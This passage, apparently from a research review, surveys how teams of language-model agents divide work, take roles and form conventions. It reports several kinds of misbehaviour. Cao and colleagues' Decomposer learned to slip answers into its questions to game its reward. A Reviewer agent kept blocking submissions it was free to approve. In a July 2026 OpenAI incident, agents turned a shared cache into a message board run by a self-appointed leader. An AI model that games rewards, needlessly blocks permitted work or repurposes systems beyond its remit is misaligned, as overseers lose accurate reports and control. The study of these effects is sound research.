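A team needs only one quick agent at each step, and it can be a different agent each time, whereas when agents work separately, the same agent must be quick at every step. The formula assumes that agents can tell a real improvement from a false one, share it without overhead, and keep searching in different ways. If five agents follow only two lines of thought, they find improvements about as fast as two agents would.

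The main test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules and goals players must discover. Each team consisted of three or five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a shared folder for findings, failed ideas and scores. A team counted as solving a game if any member cleared every level.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved, working separately | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved, working as a team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
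| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

A team of *k* agents therefore matched at least 4*k* separate ones. However, the whole advantage comes from four of the 25 games, the only ones that teams of five ever solved. On one of these, teams of five succeeded in 65% of attempts, while none of 64 agents working alone did. The games are no longer hard for the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the result concerns agents near the limit of their ability.

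More computation doesn't explain the gain. Teams of five produced nearly twice as much text as five separate agents, but 33 separate agents would have produced almost five times as much as a team. On two games, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent a whole team's action budget. The agent solved one game in at most 10% of attempts, compared with 65% for the team, and never solved the other, which the team solved in 15% of attempts.

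The teams also had other help. The software made fast players wait for slower teammates, which gave everyone time to learn from the others. Along with the task, team members received a page of advice, which included switching to a different kind of approach after three attempts without progress. Park and colleagues describe this advice only for teams, though some of it might also help an agent that works alone.

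The records of a packing puzzle show more directly how sharing helped. The agents wrote programs to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, and the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A teammate implemented the idea from the agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to take the lead. A third agent then counted contact with the rectangle's sides as well.

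Sharing can also lead to a division of labor. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. They began with different designs. When one agent's design took the lead, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, and the four then improved different parts of it. The team got the program down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of the agents working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of. No one could have assigned those parts at the start, because no one knew which design would turn out best.

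Separate agents did better than teams when computation was scarce. In the games, separate agents led until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, because the teams spent their early effort on coordination. Five teammates sharing one agent's computation budget did worse than a single agent with the same budget.

Separate agents also did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single agent completed 52.5% of them, at least one of two separate agents completed 62.4%, and teams of two completed 60.7%. There were too few runs to establish a difference between the last two figures, but the results show no benefit from communication. The official tests run only after the agents stop, so an agent often can't tell whether a teammate's partial solution is worth adopting. Two separate agents also produce two finished attempts, only one of which has to be right,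 while a team produces one.

*AutoScientists* (2026) compared a full team with six isolated agents on improving the training of a small language model. From a starting score of 0.998, where lower is better, the isolated agents reached 0.9833 and the full team reached 0.9777. Some isolated agents made real improvements, but in incompatible versions of the program, so nobody could combine them. The full team also had additional members and ran 71 experiments to the isolated agents' 50, which may explain part of the difference.

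### Gains from dividing the work

A search for software vulnerabilities is easy to divide because agents can examine different programs. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21. The 45 agents discussed their work on a forum, reviewed one another's findings, and built their own tools. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. According to Anthropic, the 45 agents learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability.

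The researchers gave each separate agent a fixed area to search, while the team could search wherever it expected to find the most. The two approaches therefore differed in who divided the work as well as in whether the agents could talk. The cost per finding was similar in the code that both searched, so the experiment doesn't show that the forum made agents better at searching the same code. Much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to look elsewhere.

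That freedom left gaps in coverage. Despite its larger budget, the team missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found. Together the two searches found 275. A builder who wants complete coverage might assign every directory to an agent and also let a team roam. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. The team's 266 findings came from Claude Mythos Preview agents, while a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41.

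SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026), tested division of labor without a task list. Hundreds of initially identical agents gathered materials and built devices in a shared world. The agents designed the devices and wrote the programs that controlled them (Envisioning, *SwarmWorld*, 2026). The simulator then removed the agents and tested the devices under disturbances the agents had not seen.

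No agent was assigned a role, but some began to explore, some to build, some to maintain devices and some to carry ideas between groups. Agents mostly began to reuse a technology after seeing a device in the world rather than hearing about it, which is stigmergy in Grassé's sense. The agents also changed roles as the collection of devices matured, so these roles were phases of work more than lasting specializations.

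Agents in the shared world produced a wider and more resilient range of devices than isolated agents did, but the isolated agents' best device was still competitive. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes the conclusion that interaction is most valuable for "building and maintaining a technological ecology". These findings seem to conflict with the packing puzzle, where teams produced the best single result. One possible reason for the difference is that the packing agents could check their score at any time, while the disturbances in SwarmWorld came only after the agents had left.

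Traces help less with joining the parts. Heylighen and colleagues had about 40 anonymous people write a story and a discussion paper together by adding to what others had left. The results were creative and varied but not very coherent. Heylighen and colleagues suggest adding "metamarks", marks that guide later contributions instead of being part of the text. In the bills project, a metamark might be a note that all amounts are in cents.

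The groups of agents that built a game for Anthropic over 12 hours had a similar weakness. With the older models, the share of proposed changes merged into the shared code fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and left most of them unresolved, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. But even the Sonnet 5 agents' games ran at a speed no person could play.

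## What happens when assigned roles are removed

Anthropic's game-building groups worked under three prompts. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, without saying who should do what (degree 0). The second listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, but didn't assign agents to them. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it (degree 2). Anthropic tried groups of 10 to 80 agents on five models and found that the prompts "did not make much difference".

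The choice of model mattered much more. Only the newer models merged most of their changes, and among these only Sonnet 5 agents worked much on one another's files. Anthropic measured this code sharing as the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with each file weighted by how much of it the agent wrote. If agent A wrote 90% of the file reader and 10% of the settings file, others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so A's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

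These results don't settle whether roles matter. Anthropic averaged both measures over the three prompts, so a prompt that helped one model and hurt another would not show up. The games were also all bad, which makes it hard to detect the effect of a better division of labor. A merge rate can't show whether the agents on the artistic team did any artistic work.

### Deleting the Planner, Executor and Reviewer

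The experiment by Yang and colleagues is better suited to the question because it changes the roles and keeps almost everything else the same. A team of three agents works on a competition mathematics problem for up to six cycles, writing one after another in each cycle. If the third agent approves, the software sends the team's latest answer to an evaluator, a language model that has been given the correct answer. The run ends if the answer passes, and otherwise the evaluator returns a hint. If the third agent doesn't approve, the team starts another cycle without feedback from the evaluator.

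With roles (degree 3), the agents are a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. Without roles (degree 1), all three get the same short prompt, which also asks each for its current best answer and whether the team should submit.

Yang and colleagues measure how often the division of labor fails. They count a team as showing functional collapse if all three agents state their own final answer in the first cycle, because each agent is then solving the problem in turn instead of doing a different part of the work. On each of three open-weight models, this happened in at most 12% of first cycles with roles and at least 84.6% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, which rarely stated an answer when its prompt forbade it and nearly always stated one when the prompt didn't.

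Part of the increase comes from the role-free prompt, which asks every agent for an answer. But the contents of the messages changed too. On the two models with usable records, the Planner and the Executor calculated many more of the same numbers when they had no roles, so the Executor was largely redoing the Planner's work.

The duplication did not make the team's first answer less accurate. On gemma-4, the first answer submitted was right 80.2% of the time with or without roles. Accuracy did not clearly differ on Llama-3.3 either, and on gpt-oss it was five percentage points higher without roles. The same model played all three roles, so the Planner's plan contained little that the Executor couldn't have produced itself.

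A job title by itself seems to add even less. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared ways to specialize agents and found that GPT-4o-mini did no better on data-science tasks with only a job title than with no role. A role helped only when it came with a procedure to follow.

The teams that Yang and colleagues studied differed most after a wrong first answer. In this table, recovery is the share of runs with a wrong first answer that ended with a right one. The figures are for gemma-4 on 1,600 problems.

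| Arrangement | Degree | Recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles in the prompt | 3 | 22.2% | 84.6% |
| No roles | 1 | 60.9% | 92.1% |
| No roles, evaluator's feedback hidden | 1 | 5.1% | 81.3% |
| Roles enforced by the message format | 4 | 31.4% | 82.4% |

Role-free teams that saw the feedback also recovered more often than teams with roles on the other two models, and on a set of college science problems. Of the 236 mathematics problems that both gemma-4 teams first got wrong, only the role-free team recovered on 89, and only the team with roles recovered on 4.

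### A Reviewer that wouldn't submit

The team with roles recovered less often because its Reviewer seldom let it submit an answer. In gemma-4 runs with a wrong first answer, this team submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the role-free team. In 84 of 316 such runs, it submitted nothing and so never received a hint.

The prompt forbade the Reviewer to approve in a cycle that had just received a fail, but this rule accounts for only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles, when it was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, while the third agent of the role-free team refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent told to criticize will look for flaws. Despite the Reviewer's caution, the first answers submitted were no better.

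To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts unchanged but had the software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer said. On 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3% and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. On the same problems, the role-free team had a recovery rate of 54.9% and a final accuracy of 90.8%, too close to these results to distinguish the two teams. The team could therefore keep its division of labor and still recover well, as long as the Reviewer no longer decided whether to submit an answer.

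Removing roles can also remove feedback, because builders often pass both to agents through the same prompt templates. In the table's third row, the role-free team received no feedback, so it had no sign that its answer was wrong, and in 84.5% of failed runs it never changed that answer. A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would wrongly conclude that roles quadruple recovery.

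Yang and colleagues added the main comparison and the forced submissions after fixing their original plan, and they label both exploratory. They tried forced submission once, on one model. A more important limitation is that their evaluator checks submissions against the known answer with no penalty for submitting, which favors the team that submits most. If every submission took an hour of a person's time, a Reviewer that held back two out of three would look much better.

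Yang and colleagues also compared the teams after equal numbers of verdicts, and recovery differed by only about one percentage point. This comparison is rough because a team can't recover if the analysis cuts it off after one failed verdict, so many pairs tie automatically. Correcting a scoring error widened the gap to about three points in favor of the team with roles. Roles may therefore help a team use each hint slightly better, even if they leave it with fewer.

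It is unclear whether the problems needed a team. A single gemma-4 agent solved 86.9% of them, more than the team with roles, and used fewer than half as many model calls. The role-free team with feedback did better than the single agent, but the single-agent runs came from an earlier experiment. With gpt-oss, the team with roles did slightly better than the single agent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

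### Enforced roles and role drift

Enforcing roles should help if role prompts fail because agents ignore them. In the enforced version (degree 4), the message format prevented the Planner from stating an answer and allowed the Reviewer only to accept or criticize the Executor's answer. Recovery on Llama-3.3 rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, mainly because the Reviewer submitted more often.

But agents kept breaking the format. In 8% to 17% of runs, they used up their retries and never finished. If those runs count as failures, enforcement lowered gemma-4's accuracy by about two points and made no clear difference on the other models. Excluding them makes enforcement appear to help all three models, because only the runs that finished remain. A model judge also found no real division of labor in 7% to 19% of the enforced first cycles it checked, because the Planner could still do the calculations.

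Training can weaken a role even as the team's score improves. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this role drift. In one of their teams, a Decomposer splits a question into simpler ones, and a much smaller model, the Solver, answers them. The training rewarded the pair only for a correct final answer. The Decomposer learned to put the answer into its questions, where the Solver could copy it. The share of its questions containing the answer rose from 14% to 60%.

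When Cao and colleagues held the Decomposer to its role during training, 86% of the apparent improvement disappeared. The pair had mostly learned to let the larger model do all the work. As a result, the builder can no longer give the questions to several cheap solvers or check the reasoning one step at a time, though that might be acceptable if only the score mattered.

Cao and colleagues' second team had a Reader that was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage another component had found. To check whether it did, they swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. The Reader followed the passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterward, close to the 51% expected from a Reader that ignores passages. Its accuracy improved during training, so the score alone would not have revealed the change.

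To hold a model to its role, Cao and colleagues measure how much the role prompt changes what the model is likely to write:

$$u(h, v) = \log p(v \mid h, s_r) - \log p(v \mid h, s_0)$$

Here *h* is the text so far, *v* a possible next piece of text, *s*ᵣ the role prompt and *s*₀ a neutral prompt. Suppose the answer to a question is "Lyon". If the Decomposer would write "Lyon" next with probability 0.40 under the neutral prompt but only 0.02 under its role prompt, *u* is log(0.05), or about −3. If both probabilities are 0.40 after training, *u* is 0 and the role prompt no longer makes the answer less likely. A penalty on changes in *u*, measured relative to its average over the likely next pieces, kept both teams close to their roles but reduced accuracy somewhat.

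### Letting agents choose their own roles

A team can also have roles that nobody outside it assigns. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares four ways for agents to get their roles. The scores come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on complex business tasks, such as settling a dispute over resources among a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief.

| Arrangement | How an agent gets its role | What it can read first | Degree | Quality |
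|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns it | The coordinator's assignment | 2 | 0.640 |
| Fixed order | It chooses | Everything earlier agents have finished | 1 | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | It chooses after one round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0 or 1 | 0.510 |
| Simultaneous choice | It chooses | Roles from earlier tasks | 0 or 1 | 0.503 |

The fixed order also beat the coordinator in a larger test with 16 agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the coordinator scored 0.767. The gaps were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

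The scores warrant some caution because the tasks were synthetic and a language model graded the results for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. It gave 1 to 4 points for each, and the quality score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. Dochkina acknowledges that such a judge may prefer longer answers. Without human grades or an answer key, it is hard to tell how much a difference of 0.1 matters.

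The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how roles are assigned. In the fixed order, each agent read the finished work of every agent before it, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and didn't see one another's work. The fixed order may have done better because its agents could build on earlier results, whether or not they chose their own roles. Separating the two effects would require a team in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the agents then work in turn, each reading the work finished before it.

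The two lowest scores are evidence against simply leaving agents to choose their roles. When agents chose at the same moment, several took the same role, as expected if they need something to break ties. One round of announcements barely helped, just as one round of messages barely helped the dining philosophers. Both teams scored well below the one with a coordinator. The study's title recommends dropping hierarchy and roles, but these results support that only if the agents take turns.

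The eight-agent teams used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and in one set of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents used 115. Dochkina concludes that agents reinvent their specialization for each task. But changing roles with each task is close to the opposite of specialization, if specialization means a lasting difference in the work agents do. The number of names may also overstate how much the work varied, since a "data privacy analyst" and a "privacy compliance reviewer" could write nearly the same report.

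The agents' decisions not to take part are more informative, because they change who works. An agent that recognizes it has nothing to add avoids duplicating work. In one representative experiment with the fixed order, 60 agents contributed nothing, 38 of them by choice. The coordinator's team also had 60 idle agents, all on the coordinator's orders. In a separate test on simple tasks, about 45% of the agents in a 256-member team stayed idle, and quality was no better than with 64 members.

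Dochkina also argues that only capable models benefit from choosing their own roles. In a separate test with eight agents, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. This is weak evidence for a general capability threshold. GLM-5's agents also chose their own roles in the fixed order, and GLM-5 gained about as much from that arrangement as the other models did, so its trouble seems to be with one loose arrangement. Dochkina's explanation that weaker models withdraw too often is also doubtful, because GLM-5's agents withdrew in only 0.8% of cases and Claude's in 8.6%.

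### Differences in conversation

Agents may behave differently from one another without dividing any work. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat and asked them to plan a food delivery app. Each agent's system prompt contained only its own name and the names of the others (degree 1). Two language models then labeled every message for behavior such as leading, agreeing or discussing technical details.

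The labels give each agent a profile, and El Kandoussi compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents have the same mix of behaviors. For example, if agent A leads in 60% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while agent B does the reverse, their similarity is 0.32. The average similarity was 0.56 among the seven different models and 0.85 among eight copies of Llama 3.3, so most of the variety came from mixing models.

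The similarity among different models also depended on the prompt. It rose to 0.89 when the prompt was empty and to 0.77 when the prompt used the models' real names instead of neutral ones like Agent-A. Real names made all the agents more technical and less inclined to lead or agree.

El Kandoussi argues that the differences arise from interaction, because they nearly vanished when each agent worked alone. In groups, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of the behaviors, compared with 4.2% in isolation. But an agent on its own has no other agent to lead or agree with, so much of this drop was inevitable.

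The mixed groups also included an eighth model that could only return an error message. The others reacted to its absence in 6 of 21 runs with the basic setup. Of the 13 reactions, eight only noted that it was missing, two involved an agent taking over its task, and three involved the agents redistributing the work. El Kandoussi suggests that groups have some built-in tolerance for failure, but a builder could hardly rely on reactions this rare. The experiment didn't measure whether the plans were good.

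### A game that requires different guesses

In some tasks, agents can't succeed unless they behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents there were.

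Suppose the hidden number is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Agents that reason alike can switch between the two forever. To win, they need to make different guesses, such as seven guesses of 25 and three of 26.

Riedl tested three versions of a guessing task. In the plain version, all agents got the same instructions (degree 0). In the second, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The personas didn't tell anyone to guess high or low, so they worked like identifiers (degree 1). The third version kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and complement those guesses. This prompt included part of the solution, since it mentioned that other agents might be guessing higher or lower.

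To tell a team from a mere collection of agents, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that two agents' behavior provides together but neither provides alone. Say the next round depends on whether A and B just guessed on the same side of their fair share. A's guess alone tells an observer nothing about what comes next, and neither does B's, but the two together settle it. The opposite is redundancy. If A and B always move together, either one's guess provides the same information. The full decomposition for two agents is

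$$I(X_A, X_B; T) = U_A + U_B + R + S$$

The left side is how much the current guesses of A and B reveal about *T*, their next pair of guesses. *U* is what only one agent's guess reveals, *R* is redundancy and *S* is synergy. Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data.

On GPT-4.1, synergy was statistically significant in 37% of groups in the plain version, where nothing encouraged the agents to coordinate. The share was 44% with personas and 18% with the added prompt, which had the agents think about one another. The added prompt mainly improved alignment. The version with this prompt was the only one in which three agents' guesses, taken together, helped predict how far off the group's next total would be.

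Personas also made it more common for some agents to guess consistently higher than others or to adjust at different speeds, and the added prompt made it more common still. Yet GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups per version on each of four other models:

| Model | Groups with lasting differences: plain / personas / added prompt | Groups that won: plain / personas / added prompt |
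|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 92% / 80% | 11% / 14% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% / 77% / 86% | 53% / 59% / 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% / 77% / 86% | 60% / 75% / 71% |
| Qwen3 | 89% / 94% / 97% | 51% / 71% / 58% |

Agents running the smallest model differentiated in most groups but lost nearly every game. Their differences did not correct the total, and the agents kept overshooting in both directions. On Gemini and Qwen3, the added prompt produced more differentiation than personas alone but no more wins. With 100 groups, differences of a few points mean little, but the gains from personas on these two models are fairly large.

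Neither the content of the personas nor their variety made a detectable difference. The agents apparently needed something to tell them apart, and a hobby or a job worked as well as anything else. As with the labels in *Theory of Scene*, the personas helped only if the agents used them to make different choices.

Thinking about the other agents could also cause problems. Qwen3 agents saw that the feedback made no sense if the others had kept their guesses the same, tried to work out what the others were doing, and got stuck in endless reasoning. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

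Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted success by itself. In the game, agents had to aim at the same total while contributing different amounts to it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) likewise concludes that coordination needs a balance between synergy and redundancy. Riedl's result comes from one game, and groups that win quickly leave little data to measure, so Riedl used only the first ten rounds. A further analysis of whether the added prompt raised success by raising synergy was inconclusive.

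### When specialization is worth having

Role names and conversational habits are poor measures of specialization because neither shows who can do what. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) uses a better measure for image models, based on how closely the kind of input is related to which model handles it best. In the bills project, the score would be 0 if A were best at everything and 1 if A were best at readers, B at calculators and C at summaries.

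Even a perfect score can hide a very uneven team, so the same work adds a measure of how evenly the agents share the tasks:

$$U = \frac{H(e)}{\ln K}$$

Here *K* is the number of agents, *e* is the best agent for each task, and *H* is the entropy of *e*, which is highest when all agents are best equally often. If A is best at 98 tasks out of 100 and B and C at one each, *U* is about 0.10. Specialization could still be 1 if B's task and C's task each belong to a type of their own. Both figures describe how the work is distributed, so a team could score well on both and still produce a bad program.

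Agents can specialize without assigned roles. In the society simulated in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents with equal skills developed a stable division of labor without central coordination. They scored 0.972 on a measure of how locked in the division was, nearly as high as the 0.985 for agents with complementary skills. But agents without roles don't always specialize. In a study by Yang and colleagues, each agent solved the whole problem, even though it had information about its place in the order and could read what the others had written.

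A team can also succeed with very little division of labor. The trained agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) split into cleaners and eaters in one game. In a cooking game, they earned a high reward even though one agent did most of the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time.

Whether specialization helps depends on the task and on how the agents differ. Agents that all make the same guess usually can't win Riedl's game. But any of the three agents could solve a competition mathematics problem alone, and another attempt with feedback helped more than a tidy plan. Copies of a model have the same abilities, so dividing work between them has to help in some other way, such as saving time or space in the context window.

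In the bills project, A, B and C could each write one part of the program, or each could write the whole program and the user could keep the best one. Writing parts takes less work and is probably quicker. Writing three complete programs gives the user three chances at a correct one, and no agent has to guess whether another agent's amounts are in cents.

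## Learning a division of labor: conventions and training

In the bills project, A and B have to guess whether amounts are in cents or euros because they have never worked together. People who built such a program every week would know that amounts are in cents and that whoever wrote the last file reader writes the next one. Language model agents can acquire habits like these by keeping a record of earlier encounters in their context and acting on it, or a developer can train the habits into the model's parameters.

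### What makes a habit a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). A regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if nearly everyone in the group follows it, nearly everyone expects the others to, and each member prefers to follow it as long as the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, and there must be another regular way of acting that could have served the same purpose.

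One of Lewis's examples is a convention about who does what. Local phone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz compared two ways for artificial agents to get such rules. In one, which they called "social laws" (1995), a designer writes the rules before the agents start, for example that mobile robots keep to the right. A useful law must forbid enough to prevent collisions but leave every robot a way to reach its goals. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method finds one quickly in every large case.

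In their later work on emergent conventions (1997), the agents develop the rule themselves. They meet in pairs and play the same game repeatedly, and each agent switches to the other action when that action has recently earned it more. In simple coordination games, the whole population eventually settles on one convention, although each agent looks only at its own results.

A designed law works from the first encounter, and a supervisor can read it, but the designer has to foresee the situations it will govern. An emergent convention doesn't require that foresight, but some encounters fail before the group settles on a convention, and nobody chooses which one it will be.

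### Populations that settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested the second approach on language models. In its naming game, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group.

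Groups of agents agreed on one letter with each of the four models. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds, or roughly 30 encounters per agent. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and each should win equally often. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents without a history picked them about equally, so testing one agent on its own would have shown no bias. The bias appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time, instead of the 85% expected without bias. This asymmetry gives M a few more early successes, and agents repeat choices that succeed.

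Critics objected that the models might only be repeating what they had read about naming games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) stresses that groups favored some names even when their members started out neutral. This bias is harder to explain as repetition, because the standard theory predicts that unbiased agents will not favor any particular name.

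Calling a model for every encounter is too expensive in very large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, therefore recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and simulated the game from these probabilities. The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favored word rose from 63% to 100%. The favored word also differed by model, with groups of 24 agents tending toward "her" over "his" on Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B but toward "his" on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, even though single agents had almost the same preferences on all four models.

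*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same tables to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents and varied which agents could meet. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs. When each agent had only four fixed neighbors, "short" won in at least 94.5% of runs. So for a few word pairs, the communication links determined which convention a group adopted. Sparse links also slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve.

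Agents may not need a reward to agree. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents stopped reaching agreement at around 30 agents, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

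### From names to tasks

The naming game rewards agents for making the same choice, but a division of labor requires different ones. Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99% of first-round successes and switched after 97% of failures. This habit helps agents agree on a name, but it can prevent them from dividing work. Suppose A and B bring it to the bills project and both start on the reader. Both fail, and usually both switch to the calculator and fail again. They divide the work only when exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 2 × 0.973 × 0.027, or about 5%. This takes 19 attempts on average, compared with two if each agent flips a coin. Once they choose different tasks, the same habit keeps each agent at its task.

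That works for a fixed pair. In a large group with random partners, fixed habits don't help much. Even if half the agents always write readers and half always write calculators, two agents that meet will clash about half the time. The residents of Oberlin avoided this problem because their rule referred to a difference that both people could see. Everyone followed the same rule, but the caller and the person called did different things.

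In that form, a convention about tasks resembles a convention about names. "The lower number takes the first task" and "the lower number takes the last task" both work, as long as everyone in the group chooses the same one. So the naming results may carry over to teams whose agents have identifiers or some other visible difference. The naming experiments don't establish this, because their agents had no tasks to divide. Öz makes the same point about the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues.

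A game in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) shows how a visible difference between two players can improve their average result. Each player chooses to go or to defer. If one goes and the other defers, they get 6 and 2. If both defer, they get 3 each, and if both go, they lose 1 each. Without a signal to tell them apart, the equilibrium is for each to flip a fair coin, which gives each player 2.5 on average. If a signal assigns the two roles at random, the average rises to 4. Neither player gains by ignoring the signal, since the one assigned to defer would get −1 instead of 2 by going. Following the signal therefore meets Lewis's condition that each player prefers to conform if the other does.

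One role in the game is also better than the other, as in many real divisions of labor. People who play such games repeatedly often take turns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own preferred option in every round of a similar game instead of taking turns.

How well a model's agents choose the same action is also a poor predictor of how well they choose different ones. In the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B came close to the large commercial models at choosing the same action, even though it did so badly at choosing different ones.

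The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents turned a shared software cache into a message board, comes closer to real work. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and developed norms for communicating. But the incident is weak evidence of a convention for dividing tasks, because much of the division came from a self-appointed leader, an agent that issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters.

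### One policy in several positions

A habit that an agent keeps only in its context disappears when the session ends. Training can make the habit permanent, but copies of a model share their parameters, so training can't turn one copy into a reader specialist and another into a calculator specialist. It can only teach the model how to act in a given position. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) calls this specialization by context. The same model acts differently if its prompt includes "you are the tester" or if the shared folder already contains a reader.

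Researchers had trained roles this way before, in small neural networks that played games. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained hide-and-seek players that shared parameters and a team reward, and the players learned to divide the work. In ROMA (2020), Wang, Dong, Lesser and Zhang had each agent infer a role from what it observed, and trained agents with similar roles to behave alike. These roles had no names, so a person had to work out what each one meant from the agents' behavior.

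*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to coordinate at degree 0, without roles, ranks or permanent identifiers. Each agent sees its private evidence, messages from its neighbors and its current commitment. In one call, the model chooses an action, an optional message and any change to the commitment. The model learned by imitating decisions that GPT-4o had made from the same limited view. Training also presented each situation a second time with the neighbors reordered and renamed, and penalized the model for deciding differently.

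In the main language test, each agent holds one piece of the information and can contact only a few others. Teams of 16 succeeded 86.3% of the time and teams of 64 succeeded 58.2% of the time. With a hand-written rule instead of the trained model, success fell from 77.6% to 15.0%.

Zou and colleagues show with a related proof that training did not get around Angluin's theorem. In the language test, however, private information already made the agents different. The software around the model also helped by letting old messages expire and allowing agents to withdraw commitments. When Zou and colleagues removed conflict handling or the option to withdraw commitments, teams could no longer recover from evidence that contradicted an earlier decision.

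### Who gets the credit

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. When a team succeeds, it is hard to tell which agents' actions led to the success.

An obvious method is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been without a given agent:

$$D_i = R(\text{team}) - R(\text{team without } i)$$

Suppose the bills program needs all three parts and earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Removing A, B or C reduces the reward to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to three times the reward. Suppose instead that a fourth agent has written a second working reader. The program would still work if either reader's author were removed, so both get a credit of 0, although the program needs a reader. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every possible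 smaller team, gives sensible answers in both cases. But a team of nine agents has 512 subsets, and a single run can take hours.

Developers can instead give every agent the same credit. The software runs the task *K* times and compares each run with the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

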